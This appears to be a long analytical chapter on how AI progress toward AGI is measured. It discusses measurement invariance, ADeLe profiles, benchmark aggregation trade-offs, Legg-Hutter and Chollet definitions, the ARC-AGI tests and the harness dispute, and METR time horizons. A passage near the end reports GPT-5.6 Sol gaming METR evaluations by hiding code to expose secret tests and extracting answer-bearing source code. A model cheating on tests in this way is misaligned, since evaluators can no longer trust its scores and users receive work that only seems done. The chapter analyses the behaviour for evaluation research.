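So far the argument has taken the ten scores at face value. Yet a test that measures working memory in people may measure something else in a language model. Measurement invariance is the condition that a test measures the same thing in two populations. More exactly, two test-takers with the same level of an ability should have the same chance of each score, whichever population they belong to. The one-factor formula from the previous section shows what can go wrong, once we add a constant for each test:

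score on test *j* = τ_j + λ_j f + e_j

As before, *f* is the test-taker's ability, λ_j is how strongly the test reflects it, and e_j is everything specific to that test. The new term, τ_j, is the score we would expect from someone whose *f* is zero. If τ_j is higher for models than for people, models should score higher than people of the same ability, at every level of ability. If λ_j differs, an extra point on the test means a different amount of ability in each group. If the tests form different factors in the two groups, there is no shared *f* to compare.

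Repeating a list of digits is a plausible example. People have to hold the digits in mind, but a language model has them in its input while it answers, so its task is closer to copying. Both GPT-4 and GPT-5 got full marks for working memory with text.

GPT-5's auditory score shows the problem with grouping abilities. CHC theory puts speech, rhythm and musical judgement under one broad ability because people who are good at one tend to be good at the others. A person who scored 60 percent for "auditory processing" would probably be mediocre at most of these tasks, and we could guess one of their scores from another. GPT-5 also scored 60 percent, but it got full marks for recognising speech and zero for rhythm, musical judgement and telling apart the sounds within words. Its overall score therefore doesn't mean it is moderately good across these tasks, and we can't guess one of its scores from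 another.

The ADeLe Team, which built a rival framework, gives a general reason to expect this. The structure that factor analysis finds in people is useful because the human population changes little and psychologists spent decades building varied tests, but the population of AI models changes every few months. AI may also need a different range of tests, just as psychologists use different tests for children and adults. Prunty and colleagues add that AI systems don't share our evolutionary history or development. Standard psychological tests are also short and often well known, so the questions or close copies of them may have been in a model's training data. A model that passes a test of understanding other people's beliefs may have learned only the pattern of such questions.

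Burnell and colleagues reply that some aspects of human cognition probably won't matter for AI, and that AI will probably have faculties people lack, such as reading text directly without seeing it. They call their list a starting point and say it covers what a system can do, regardless of how it does it. Keeping questions secret would address the problem of memorised answers, and varying their format would make it harder to pass with a trick that works on one kind of question. Hendrycks and colleagues ask evaluators to rephrase questions or use similar new ones.

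Both groups could also reply that their lists state what an AI must be able to do to count as AGI, and that a list of requirements can be reasonable even if the abilities on it aren't correlated in models. A building inspector checks the wiring and the roof without assuming that houses with good wiring have good roofs. I think this reply answers the complaint about grouping, at least when evaluators report the items separately. It doesn't help with the digits, though, because if a model passes a memory test by copying, the test hasn't checked its memory.

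Statisticians can test for invariance if they have scores from many people and many models on the same tasks. DeepMind's human sample would supply the human scores, which are now mostly missing.

### Profiles instead of totals

A capability profile reports separate scores on several abilities without adding them up. The most developed version is ADeLe, short for AI evaluation with Demand Levels, which Zhou and colleagues published in *Nature* in 2026. It describes tasks and models on the same 18 scales, including reasoning, attention, metacognition and knowledge of different sciences.

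For each scale, experts write a rubric that describes each level of demand. In the related system that Prunty and colleagues built for workplaces, level 0 means a task doesn't need the ability, level 1 means most adults could meet the demand, and level 5 means only a small minority could. A language model then uses the rubrics to rate thousands of benchmark questions. A question about the right dose of a drug, for instance, might get level 3 for medical knowledge, level 2 for calculation and level 0 for social understanding.

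Researchers then give the questions to an AI model and plot its success rate at each level of demand. The level at which it starts to fail is its score on that scale. Prunty and colleagues compare this to the high jump. Knowing that an athlete can clear two metres is much more useful than knowing that she cleared 85 percent of her attempts, because the percentage depends on the height of the bar.

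Prunty and colleagues defend using one AI model to describe questions that test other AI models, which may seem circular. They say that the annotating model only applies rubrics written by human experts, and that studies have found good agreement between such annotations and those of experts.

A profile can then predict whether a model will answer a new question correctly, by comparing the question's demands with the model's levels. The ADeLe Team tested this on 15 models. They scored the predictions by AUROC, the chance that a question the model gets right had a higher predicted chance of success than one it gets wrong. Guessing gives 0.5, and a perfect ordering gives 1. The average across models was 0.82 for new questions from familiar tasks and 0.80 for unfamiliar tasks, where scores ranged from 0.73 for the smallest Llama model to 0.85 for GPT-4o.

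The small drop on unfamiliar tasks is impressive, because plain benchmark scores give the least guidance there. But the measure depends only on the order of the predictions, so a profile's predictions could score well and still be too optimistic for every question. The newest models in the study date from around the start of 2025, and all the scales concern language tasks. The team acknowledges that much more powerful models and AI agents have appeared since, and has asked other researchers to help build new versions.

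The same annotations can show what a benchmark tests. For 14 benchmarks, the team compared the abilities the makers said they were measuring with the abilities the questions demanded. On ADeLe's scales, the two did not overlap for nine of the benchmarks, including sets of questions from the SAT and LSAT admission tests. SciBench had the most overlap, at 40 percent. A benchmark maker could use this analysis to check which abilities a mixed set of questions mainly tests before publishing a score.

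The team has found that it matters little which list of abilities researchers start with, provided they test how well it predicts results and keep the scales that help. That seems right if the aim is prediction. Hendrycks and Burnell, however, use the list to define AGI. Dropping long-term memory because no current model's results depend on it would simplify the predictions but make the definition wrong.

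### What a profile leaves open

Profiles can answer some overall questions, such as whether one model dominates another or whether a model still falls below the human median on some faculty. They can't determine which of two models is more capable when each leads on a different faculty, or whether progress as a whole has sped up. If progress in reasoning has slowed while progress in planning has sped up, the answer again depends on the weights, and also on whether one level of reasoning is equivalent to one level of planning.

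A user with a particular purpose can supply the weights. Prunty and colleagues asked 410 employees in six occupational areas how important each ability was for their work, then used the answers to weight the ability profiles of six AI systems. Like any sum, the resulting score doesn't show whether a system meets the minimum that a task requires. Prunty and colleagues warn of this limit and recommend the score for choosing which uses to try first.

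Each entry in a profile also depends on weights. To give a system one score for "memory", DeepMind has to combine several memory tasks, and Burnell and colleagues leave open whether to use a simple average or a statistical model. Averaging can hide differences between tasks. *Harbor Adapters and Harbor-Index* (2026), a study of tests for AI agents, applied principal component analysis twice to the same results. The largest component explained 67.1 percent of the variation across whole benchmarks but only 32.0 percent across individual tasks. Some of this difference is probably noise, since chance affects a single task more than an average of many, and the table of results had just 16 rows for 5,896 tasks. But noise may not be the only cause. In 17 of 54 benchmarks, results from other benchmarks predicted a task better than results from the same benchmark did, so the way tasks are grouped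 into benchmarks is an imperfect guide to which ones belong together.

### The cost of combining different tests

Combining many abilities into one ranking involves a trade-off, which Zhang and Hardt (2024) measured in *Inherent Trade-Offs between Diversity and Stability in Multi-Task Benchmarks*. They treat each task as a voter and each model as a candidate. Arrow's theorem applies directly to benchmarks that combine only the rankings from each task, and the usual failure is that adding a model can change the order of two others.

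Zhang and Hardt give an example with three models and nine tasks, in which models are ranked by how often they beat the others. The first two models tie with 10 wins each. Zhang and Hardt then add a fourth model without changing the order of the original three on any task. The first model now has 16 wins (the paper has 17, apparently a slip) and the second has 19, so adding an unrelated model breaks the tie.

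The theorem doesn't apply to benchmarks that average scores, such as the AGI Score, because they use how far models lead one another on each task as well as their order. But this requires leads on different tasks to be comparable. Zhang and Hardt show how fragile this comparability is by replacing some of a task's official answers with random ones. The models' expected order on that task stays the same, but the gaps between them shrink, so the task counts for less in the average.

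In the first section's example, system A scores 80 in mathematics and 20 on long tasks, and system B scores 50 and 60, so B leads by 55 to 50 on a plain average. Suppose that half the official answers for the long tasks are wrong, and that neither system matches a wrong answer by luck. Their scores on long tasks fall to 10 and 30. B still scores three times as high as A on those tasks, but A now leads overall by 45 to 40.

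Zhang and Hardt measured how much such irrelevant changes could shift the model rankings in 18 benchmarks, seven that average scores and eleven that combine rankings. They also measured each benchmark's diversity, meaning how differently its tasks rank the models, and found that more diverse benchmarks were more sensitive to these changes. The two extremes are a benchmark that repeats a single task, which is perfectly stable but has no diversity, and one whose tasks rank models at random. None of the 18 had a better trade-off between diversity and stability than a straight line between these extremes.

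The result has limits. The researchers looked for the changes that would disturb each ranking most, so ordinary errors should disturb it less. Their measure also counts random disagreement between tasks as diversity, so noise can make a benchmark look broader than it is. Majority voting can still give a consistent ranking when the models line up along one dimension, as Gordienko and colleagues showed. A measure of general intelligence based on human faculties is unlikely to meet that condition, because its makers choose faculties that differ from one another, and current models are good at some and bad at others.

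## Can a theory of intelligence supply the dimension?

A theory that defines intelligence as a single quantity might determine how much each human faculty should count, because the weights would follow from the definition. A list of the faculties doesn't determine those weights. Researchers have worked out two such definitions in mathematical detail. Shane Legg and Marcus Hutter define intelligence as success across all possible environments, and François Chollet defines it as efficiency at learning new skills.

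### Success in every computable environment

In 2007, Legg and Hutter reviewed some 70 definitions of intelligence and condensed them into one sentence, which Chollet (2019), in *On the Measure of Intelligence*, quotes: intelligence is "an agent's ability to achieve goals in a wide range of environments". Their paper *Universal Intelligence* (2007) turns that sentence into a formula:

Υ(π) = Σ_{μ∈E} 2^(−K(μ)) V(π, μ)

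Here π is the agent, a rule for choosing each action from everything it has seen. An environment μ responds to each action with an observation and a reward, and E is the set of all environments that a computer program could produce. V(π, μ) is the agent's expected total reward in environment μ, scaled to be at most 1. K(μ) is the length, in bits, of the shortest program that produces μ. Each extra bit halves an environment's weight, so an environment with a 10-bit program counts four times as much as one with a 12-bit program.

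This seems to solve the problem that Raji and colleagues found in broad benchmarks. The list of tasks contains every computable environment, and program length determines their weights, so nobody has to decide whether mathematics matters more than planning.

Some preference among environments is also unavoidable. Pfister and Jud (2025), in *Understanding and Benchmarking Artificial Intelligence*, explain this with the "no free lunch" theorems, which show that all algorithms perform equally well on average across all possible optimisation problems. Most of those problems have no pattern to learn. An agent can do better than average only on a subset of them, such as problems with regularities. A preference for short programs favours worlds with such regularities, but Pfister and Jud stress that the regularities are an assumption about the worlds an agent will meet.

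Nobody can calculate an agent's exact score, because no program can find K for every environment. Legg and Hutter offered the formula as a definition, and a practical test would have to approximate it. A worse problem would remain even with unlimited computing power.

### The choice of reference machine

The length of a program depends on the language it is written in. A language with a built-in command for setting up a chessboard makes chess a very simple environment, while another language might need thousands of bits to describe the board. Legg and Hutter's formula therefore needs a reference machine, the idealised computer on which program lengths are measured.

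In the first section, system A scores 80 in mathematics and 20 on long tasks, and system B scores 50 and 60. Suppose these are the only two environments and their weights are rescaled to add up to 1.

| Shortest programs | Weight on mathematics | A's score | B's score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mathematics 10 bits, long tasks 12 bits | 0.8 | 68 | 52 |
| Mathematics 12 bits, long tasks 10 bits | 0.2 | 32 | 58 |

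A change of two bits in each program is enough to reverse the ranking.

Switching reference machines may change the formula's weights enormously. The usual defence is that machines can't disagree by very much, because a programmer can write a translator from one machine's language to another's, so switching lengthens any program by at most the translator's length. That limit is reassuring when the programs are millions of bits long and the translator is short. But each bit changes a weight by a factor of two, so a 100-bit translator allows a weight to change by a factor of about 10^30. The formula also puts most of its weight on short programs, where the translator's length matters most.

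In *Bad Universal Priors and Notions of Optimality* (2015), Jan Leike and Hutter proved that for any computable agent, some reference machine gives it a score as close to the maximum as one likes. The proof uses a machine whose shortest programs describe worlds that stop giving rewards forever once the agent departs from a chosen rule of behaviour. If the rule is "always press the left button", an agent that does nothing else scores close to the maximum. They also showed that AIXI, a theoretical agent that gets the highest possible score on the machine it was designed for, can score close to the minimum on another machine. They concluded that the measure is subjective.

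These machines are contrived, and nobody would choose one in good faith. Excluding them by requiring a simple, natural reference machine would mean choosing a language in which to measure simplicity. Even sensible machines could produce different rankings of systems as different as A and B. The rankings must match only where one system dominates the other.

### Skill and the cost of acquiring it

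Chollet objects to measuring success alone. A developer with unlimited training data, or unlimited freedom to build in knowledge, can "buy" any level of skill for a system. A person who plays chess well must have learned it, because nobody is born knowing chess, so the skill is evidence of a more general ability to learn. A chess program's skill may only be evidence of its programmers' ability. Chollet therefore defines intelligence by how efficiently a system acquires skills. Leaving out an average over different possible courses of training, each task contributes

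value × skill × generalization difficulty / (prior knowledge + experience)

and a system's intelligence is the average contribution over all the tasks in some scope. Skill is how well the system ends up doing the task. Generalization difficulty is how much of the solution the system could not have taken straight from its training examples. Prior knowledge is what the system had at the start that helps with the task, and experience is the relevant information it received while learning.

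Suppose two systems both reach a skill of 0.8 on a task, so an ordinary benchmark would rank them equal. The task has a value of 1 and a generalization difficulty of 0.5, and both systems started with prior knowledge of 0.1. One needed experience of 0.3, so its contribution is 0.4/0.4 = 1. The other needed 0.7, so its contribution is 0.4/0.8 = 0.5.

Chollet's definition of intelligence takes a position that most benchmarks avoid, because it rules out progress that comes only from more training on the test's subject. But it doesn't determine which tasks to include. If system A learns mathematics efficiently and system B learns long tasks efficiently, which ranks higher depends on the scope and on the value of each task, and the formula needs both as inputs. Chollet measures difficulty, knowledge and experience by program length, so those quantities also depend on a reference machine. According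 to Pfister and Jud, he accepts that many ways of measuring intelligence may be valid and argues for a human scope, on the grounds that we can only assess areas relevant to people.

### From the definition to coloured grids

Chollet's 2019 paper also introduced a test, now called ARC-AGI-1, as a rough stand-in for its definition of intelligence. Each task shows a few pairs of coloured grids, up to 30 by 30 cells, in which some rule turns the first grid into the second. The rule might be to mirror the grid or recolour certain cells. The test-taker has to work out the rule and apply it to a new grid, and a single wrong cell means failure.

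| Part of the definition | How ARC-AGI-1 handles it | What it leaves unmeasured |
|---|---|---|
| Skill | Share of grids completed exactly | Partly correct answers |
| Prior knowledge | Tasks need only basic ideas, such as objects and symmetry | How much else a system brings with it |
| Experience | A few examples per task; secret test tasks | Earlier practice on similar tasks |
| Generalization difficulty | Every task has a different rule | The difficulty itself, which has no number |
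| Scope | Grid puzzles that people can solve | Every other kind of skill |

The ARC score measures only skill. The design is meant to limit prior knowledge and experience so that differences in skill reflect differences in learning, but nobody divides the score by either one. If a developer trains a model on a million similar puzzles, the model should count as less intelligent under the definition for the same level of skill, but the training can only help its ARC score.

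The best entry in the 2020 contest solved about 20 percent of the secret tasks by trying huge numbers of combinations of hand-written operations. The record was 30 percent in 2023 and 53.5 percent in 2024. In December 2024, OpenAI's o3 reached 87.5 percent on a similar set, at an estimated computing cost of $3,460 per task. A cheaper version scored 75.7 percent for about $20 per task.

ARC-AGI-2, released in March 2025, kept the same format but used rules that take several steps of reasoning. People need about five minutes per task, compared with about 30 seconds for the first version. The winner of the 2025 contest, which limited computing power, scored 24 percent. By November 2026, the best model scored 95.8 percent on ARC-AGI-2 and several models shared the top score of 98.5 percent on ARC-AGI-1, according to ARC Prize's *Results*.

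The ARC Prize Foundation, the nonprofit that runs the tests, doesn't count all of this as progress in learning. Its paper *ARC-AGI-3* (2026) argues that developers have, deliberately or not, trained models on such a dense sample of similar puzzles that the models hardly need to adapt. ARC Prize found one clue while testing Google's Gemini 3 Deep Think. The prompt contained only numbers and never mentioned ARC, but the model's reasoning referred to 3 as green and 6 as magenta, which is ARC's colour code. This shows that the model had seen ARC material, but not how much that raised its score.

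### The objection from mass trial and error

Pfister and Jud, of the Lab42 research institute, which ran two of the ARC contests, argue that ARC-AGI-1 rewarded something other than intelligence even without such training. First, every task has the same underlying structure. The basic ideas behind the rules amount to a small set of operations, and the solver has to find the right combination. It never has to work out how to represent the problem, which is often the hardest part. Second, the solver can check any candidate rule against the example pairs before answering, so it can try enormous numbers of poor guesses and submit the one that fits.

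Most problems outside mathematics and puzzles don't let a solver try out answers without consequences. Pressing the wrong buttons on a coffee machine, for example, spoils the drink. A robot can rehearse in a simulation only if its makers already understand the situation well enough to simulate it. Pfister and Jud conclude that o3's score came from knowledge and computing power used in an effective search, not from intelligence. Chollet himself attributed o3's cost to a search through a vast number of possible programs.

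The point about checking answers is a convincing reason to limit what we infer from the score, but the conclusion about o3 goes too far. Searching well among a vast number of combinations requires some sense of which are promising, and choosing what to try first may be part of what people mean by intelligence.

Pfister and Jud would replace ARC with tests in about ten unfamiliar worlds. In one, the system might control a robot on a simulated Mars and build a shelter for astronauts. In another, it might use an alien body to make a chemical on a gas planet in a four-dimensional universe. No system would enter the same world twice. They reject Chollet's restriction to a human scope because it might build human assumptions into AI and because AI could be useful in domains where human skills are no help.

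They define an agent as more intelligent the more efficiently it achieves more diverse goals in more diverse worlds with less knowledge, but they acknowledge that this doesn't specify how to measure diversity or weigh the factors against each other. Someone who generates worlds at random must also decide how likely each kind is. In Legg and Hutter's measure, the choice of reference machine determines those likelihoods. A human scope is narrower but better for judging how close AI is to human-level general intelligence, because skill in a world very unlike ours, such as a four-dimensional gas planet, is weak evidence about that.

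### How ARC-AGI-3 scores a game

ARC-AGI-3, released in March 2026, replaced the puzzles with small video games that have no instructions. The player sees a grid of 64 by 64 cells and can take up to seven kinds of action, such as pressing a key or selecting a cell. The player has to discover what the actions do and what counts as winning. The foundation set out to measure learning efficiency directly, and *ARC Prize 2025* (2026) describes the design goal as "easy for humans, hard for AI".

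The score for one level is

S = min(1.15, (h/a)²)

where *a* is the number of actions the AI took and *h* is a human baseline, roughly the median among people who completed the level. (The formula as typeset in *ARC-AGI-3* squares the 1.15 as well, but the text gives a maximum of 115 percent.) If a person needs 10 actions and the AI needs 20, it scores 25 percent. If it needs 100, it scores 1 percent. A level it doesn't finish scores zero.

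A game with *n* levels, of which the AI completes the first *k*, then scores

E = min((1 + … + k)/(1 + … + n), (1·S_1 + … + n·S_n)/(1 + … + n))

Later levels count more because they require the player to combine what it has learned. In a game with five levels, the last has a third of the weight and the first has a fifteenth. The first term caps the score so that very fast play on easy levels can't make up for unfinished ones. An AI that completes only the first four levels can score at most 10/15, or about 67 percent. The overall score is the average over all games.

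This comes closer to Chollet's definition than the earlier tests did, because actions are a form of experience and each one counts against the AI's score. It also answers part of Pfister and Jud's objection, since a player who tries everything will score close to zero. But it counts only experience gained during the game. It still doesn't penalize training before the game or thinking between moves, as *Transforming Integer Grids to Spatial Intuition* (2026) points out. ARC Prize calls it an "opinionated decision" to represent data, time, computing power and risk by the number of actions.

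The designers checked that the games differ from one another. They considered two games too similar if one program could solve both and was at least 50 percent shorter than two separate programs combined. This test uses program length much as Chollet's theory does, but it measures how far the games are from each other, not how far they are from a model's training.

The definition also doesn't determine the squaring or the level weights. Suppose one system finishes every level but takes twice as many actions as people, while another matches people on the first three of five levels and then gets stuck. The first scores 25 percent and the second 40. Without the squaring, the first would score 50 percent and rank higher. ARC Prize squares the ratio to separate near-human play from much less efficient play, which is reasonable, but someone who cares mainly about whether AI can finish the games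 would prefer the unsquared ratio.

A score of 100 percent on ARC-AGI-3 is much better than an ordinary person's first attempt. ARC Prize says that humans can solve 100 percent of the games, but this means only that at least two of the ten people who tried each game finished it. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) estimates from game records that the average tester would have scored 48 percent on the public games.

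### From 0.5 percent to 99.9 percent

At launch, Claude Opus 4.6 had the best score, 0.50 percent, on the semi-private games, which ARC Prize keeps secret and uses to test leading models. ARC Prize's *Analyzing GPT-5.5 & Opus 4.7 with ARC-AGI-3* reported lower scores for two newer models that spring, 0.43 percent for GPT-5.5 and 0.18 percent for Opus 4.7. GPT-5.6 Sol reached 7.8 percent in July. Two weeks later, ARC Prize's *Claude Opus 5* (2026) reported that Opus 5 scored 30.16 percent.

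In September, ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* reported two scores for the same model, 62.7 and 99.9 percent. The difference came from the harness, the software that shows the game to the model, passes on its moves and controls what it can remember. ARC Prize's Standard harness is the same for every company's models and carries forward only the notes a model writes. The Provider Adapter harness uses the developer's own features, which for Astra kept its private reasoning from one move to the next and compressed long histories.

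| Astra's reasoning effort | Standard harness (%) | Provider Adapter (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Maximum | 62.7 | 98.6 |
| High | 54.8 | 99.9 |
| Medium | 38.6 | 98.4 |
| Low | 17.5 | 98.0 |
| None | 35.2 | 96.7 |

The harness affected Astra's score more than reasoning effort did. TNW's *OpenAI's AGI number came from a harness, not the model* points out that Astra scored 34 points higher with reasoning switched off in OpenAI's harness than at full effort in the Standard one. TNW also corrected its own published comparison between Astra's 99.9 percent and GPT-5.6 Sol's 7.8 percent. Sol's score came from the Standard harness, where Astra's best was 62.7 percent, so the gain on the same harness was about 55 points, not 92.

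### A model or a whole system?

OpenAI had raised the issue in July, after wondering why a model that solved open problems in mathematics was so bad at simple games. It found that the official harness discarded the model's private reasoning after every move, so the model had to work out the game again each time. The harness also dropped the oldest moves once the history grew too long. When OpenAI kept the reasoning and summarised old material instead of deleting it, GPT-5.6 Sol's score on the public games rose from 13.3 to 38.3 percent, and the model produced a sixth as much output. OpenAI concluded that tests rarely measure a model in isolation.

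According to The Decoder, ARC Prize replied that its standard approach, which uses no provider-specific settings, keeps comparisons fair. It also had good evidence for distrusting harnesses. Before launch, it had hired researchers to build harnesses around three public games, then tested those harnesses on other games. In a variant of one game, a harness from Duke University raised Opus 4.6's score from 0 to 97.1 percent. In another game, the model scored 0 with or without the harness. Such a harness adds its makers' knowledge of certain games, which is the prior knowledge Chollet wanted to keep out of the score.

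OpenAI's settings are different because they contain no strategy for the games and OpenAI uses them in its ordinary products. They also seem closer to the conditions of the human test, since people remember their thoughts between moves. The 99.9 percent is therefore the better measure of whether an available AI system can learn these games as efficiently as people. The 62.7 percent measures how well a model performs with the same limited memory as models from other companies, which depends partly on how good it is at writing notes to itself. Astra may have done better in the Standard harness with no reasoning than with a little because it then put more of its thinking into notes, which were kept between moves, but ARC Prize didn't test this.

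So neither score measures the model alone. ARC Prize originally planned to base official results on one shared setup, but now publishes both scores. It still believes that a future AGI should be able to solve the games in the Standard harness, but Chollet's definition doesn't specify whether a system's memory features are part of the system.

Efficiency also depends on what one counts, and Astra is more efficient than people by actions but far less efficient by cost. With the Provider Adapter at maximum effort, it used fewer actions than the human baseline on 96 percent of levels. The 99.9 percent run cost about $18,800, or about $340 for each of the 55 games, while ARC Prize paid people about $13 per game attempted, before bonuses.

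### What a perfect score means

By late November 2026, ARC Prize's results table listed 100 percent on ARC-AGI-3 for GPT-6.2, 99.09 for Gemini 4 Carbon and 97.72 for Claude Fable 5.2. The table doesn't list the harness, but its 99.95 percent for GPT-6 matches the Provider Adapter result, so the table probably shows the better of the two scores.

Other models remain far behind, including some that do well on the older tests. An October version of DeepSeek V4.1 Flash scored 94.5 percent on ARC-AGI-1, only four points below Gemini 4 Carbon, but 5.81 percent on ARC-AGI-3. Differences in harness may explain part of that gap, but the three tests clearly aren't interchangeable measures of one quantity, even though they come from the same definition. ARC Prize kept that definition while changing the task from spotting a rule, to combining several rules, to exploring an unfamiliar game. Each time,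 it looked for tasks that people could do and the latest models couldn't.

Live Science's *OpenAI claims we've entered the AGI era* quotes OpenAI's Greg Brockman, who suggested at Astra's launch that people may one day date the creation of AGI to "about this model". ARC Prize called Astra's result a major milestone but said it was not claiming that Astra is AGI. It defines AGI as a system that can acquire any skill a human can, as efficiently as a human can, but its games are small, predictable and closed-ended. Pfister and Jud's criticism that ARC tests a narrow kind of problem therefore still applies, and ARC Prize largely concedes it.

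This position is consistent if passing the test is necessary for AGI but not sufficient. A system isn't yet general if it can't learn games most people find manageable, but it may still lack something else once it can. The score then doesn't measure how close a system is to AGI. Scores of half a percent for Opus 4.6 in March and 62.7 percent for Astra in September didn't mean that the models were that far along the way. ARC Prize had said that its official leaderboard should help the public sense "how close" models are to human-level general intelligence. A list of requirements can do that only if somebody knows how many remain and how hard each one is.

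ARC Prize is now considering tests of open-ended innovation and of recursive self-improvement, meaning AI that improves AI. Both involve learning to do something new, so they fit Chollet's definition, but the definition gives no basis for deciding which should come next or how much each should count.

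## Can human working time or economic value supply the dimension?

Chollet's definition still requires someone to decide which skills count. Working hours and money might help, because people already use both to compare very different kinds of work. Drafting a contract and fixing a bug have little in common, but a client may pay four hours' wages for either. METR, a nonprofit that tests what AI systems can do on their own, measures AI progress in hours of human work. GDPval and the Remote Labor Index instead use the labour market to choose their tasks.

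### How METR calculates a time horizon

A model's time horizon is the length of task, in skilled-human working time, that it completes at a stated success rate. When METR introduced the measure in March 2025, no single test was both easy enough for GPT-2 and hard enough for the latest models, so METR combined three. As Second Thoughts' *Finally, A Way to Measure AI Progress; Everyone's Misreading It* explains, one has 66 single-step software tasks that take people 1 to 30 seconds. Another has research problems on which most experts can make progress in eight hours. The third fills the gap between them with tasks in software, machine learning and cybersecurity.

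METR timed skilled people doing the tasks. Marcus's *The latest AI scaling graph* describes one task, writing code that matches payments across time zones and currencies without counting any twice. The instructions are 3,000 words long, and human experts took an average of 23 hours and 37 minutes.

AI models then attempt the same tasks, and METR fits a curve to each model's results:

P(success) = σ(β(log₂ h − log₂ t))

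Here *t* is how long a task takes people, *h* is the model's 50 percent time horizon (the task length at which it should succeed half the time), and σ is the S-shaped function used in the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI). The slope β is how quickly success falls as tasks get longer. Because the formula uses logarithms, lengthening a task from one minute to two has the same effect on the odds of success as lengthening it from one hour to two.

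The Decoder's *Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 can tackle some tasks lasting nearly five hours* reports that the model had a 50 percent horizon of 4 hours 49 minutes and an 80 percent horizon of 27 minutes on METR's original tasks. These two points determine the curve relating success to task length. The odds of success are 4 to 1 at 27 minutes and 1 to 1 at 289 minutes, about 3.4 doublings longer, so each doubling of task length cuts the odds by about a third. If the curve holds for shorter tasks, the 95 percent horizon is about two minutes.

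METR therefore has to choose a success rate as well as a set of tasks, and the rate it chooses can change how models compare. Opus 4.5 had the longest horizon of any model at 50 percent success, but at 80 percent it was about level with older models. The 50 percent horizon may matter to someone who can check the work and discard failures, but someone who needs the work to be right the first time needs a horizon measured at 80 percent or higher.

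### Why human hours?

METR's measure is easy to understand because everyone has some idea of what a four-hour task is, while a score of 63 on an index means little to most people. A METR researcher, in Planned Obsolescence's *I underestimated AI capabilities again* (2026), calls human time the most useful way to make benchmark results intuitive. Human time also lets METR put easy and hard tests on one scale, and it is relevant to the practical question of autonomy, or how much work people can hand over before they have to step in.

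A scale based on human working time assumes that tasks that take people longer are also harder for AI. But multiplying two 100-digit numbers by hand takes a person a long time, while a simple computer program does it almost instantly. A test suite full of such problems would give the program an enormous time horizon. METR's tasks avoid this problem only to the extent that human time predicts which of them AI models fail, so the choice of tasks still matters. Marcus praises the care that went into METR's tasks but objects to using human time to measure their difficulty.

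The time a task takes also depends on who does it. In *Against the METR graph*, Witkin complains that METR timed too few people and used a biased sample of its researchers' peers. An expert who already knows a piece of software may finish a task much faster than an equally skilled programmer who has never seen it. If the people in METR's sample had all been twice as fast, every task length, and therefore every horizon, would have halved. The ranking of models and the doubling time would have stayed the same, but a model said to do "a day's work" would have been said to do half a day's.

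### Beyond clean software tasks

The horizons cover a narrow range of work, so METR examined horizons in other fields in its 2025 study *How Does Time Horizon Vary Across Domains?* Horizons for mathematics, science questions and programming were broadly similar and doubled every few months. Horizons for using a computer through its screen were roughly 40 to 100 times shorter, though they also grew quickly. Tesla's self-driving system improved much more slowly. The same model could therefore have a horizon of an hour in one field and about a minute in another, so a single figure for "AI" would depend on the weight given to each field.

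Some of that comparison relied on rough estimates of human time, and computer use has improved a lot since. But Epoch AI's *Have AI capabilities accelerated?* gives a reason to expect differences between fields to persist. Developers can train models with reinforcement learning where a computer can check the answer, as in much of mathematics and programming. Progress on tasks that are harder to check may not have sped up as much.

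Messiness matters within software too. Witkin quotes METR's own list of differences between its tasks and real work. Every task can be scored by a computer, which limits how far the tasks can include open-ended work and value judgements. No task involves coordinating or competing with other agents, few require careful use of limited resources, and a mistake rarely has serious consequences. Lee (2026), in *Why it’s getting harder to measure AI performance*, adds that at work it may be unclear what needs doing, and people may disagree afterwards about whether someone did it well.

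METR rated the longer tasks in its original study for messiness and found that models did worse on the messier ones than task length alone would predict. But success rates rose at similar speeds on messy and clean tasks, which supports using horizons to follow a trend, at least within the range of messiness METR tested. A 12-hour horizon still doesn't show that a model can take over any 12-hour project.

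### Running out of long tasks

The clearest problem with the time horizon now is that models have become too good for the test.

| Model | 50 percent time horizon |
|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | About 30 seconds |
| GPT-4 | About 4 minutes |
| o1 | About 40 minutes |
| GPT-5 | About 3 hours |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | About 12 hours |
| Claude Mythos Preview | At least 16 hours |

The first five figures are from Lee, who points out that METR's uncertainty interval for Opus 4.6 ran from 5 to 66 hours. To find where a model starts to fail, METR needs many tasks that are too hard for the model. In *Time Horizon 1.1*, METR (2026) more than doubled the number of tasks estimated to take people at least eight hours, from 14 to 31. It also changed or removed tasks that had confusing instructions, scoring errors or easy ways to cheat. Yet METR's *February 2026 progress report* (2026) already described the larger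 set as nearly saturated.

Mythos Preview then reached the top of the range. *AI can do the work. Companies still aren't sure they trust it*, from Faster, Please!, reports METR's caution that measurements at around 16 hours are noisy. Marcus's *Misplaced panic over AI progress* argued that plenty of room remained at 80 percent success, in reply to people who thought Mythos had broken the chart. He's right, since the 80 percent horizon for Mythos was about four hours. Switching to 80 percent would let METR keep using its tasks for longer, but it would change what the chart measures.

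Cheating caused a different problem in June, when METR (2026) evaluated GPT-5.6 Sol and detected more cheating than in any other public model it had tested with the same basic agent software. For example, the model hid code in its trial submissions to reveal a task's secret tests, and it extracted source code that contained the expected answer. METR got three incompatible values for the horizon, depending on how it scored the cheating.

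Suppose a model attempts a task ten times, solves it honestly three times, cheats four times and fails three times. Its success rate is 30 percent if cheating counts as failure, 70 percent if it counts as success and 50 percent if the evaluator excludes those attempts. Each rule measures something different. Counting cheating as failure makes sense for estimating how much honest work the model will deliver, but it may underestimate what the model could do if it tried to solve the task properly.

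METR has since relied on other evidence as well. Its September evaluation of Claude Opus 5.5 used five tasks, including a low-budget version of a contest to train a language model quickly and another that tested conceptual arguments (METR, 2026). METR's next update on public models, in November, was *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026). Its full title adds that these capabilities "are getting harder to measure".

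### Horizons on real research work

Companies can get a less artificial measure than a test by recording how well AI does their own work. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) estimates how often the company's agents complete research tasks without help.

| Estimated human time | Success in March 2026 (%) | Success in October 2026 (%) |
|---|---|---|
| 2 to 4 hours | 23 | 46 |
| 4 to 8 hours | 13 | 35 |

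These averages combine types of task with very different success rates. In OpenAI's breakdown, agents succeeded at 79 percent of tasks that involved monitoring training runs, but only 25 percent of those that involved writing code for the systems that run finished models. A company could raise its overall success rate by giving agents more monitoring to do. Infobae's *OpenAI reveló que sus agentes de inteligencia artificial ya completan casi la* (2026) notes OpenAI's warning that changes in what researchers delegate may explain part of the improvement.

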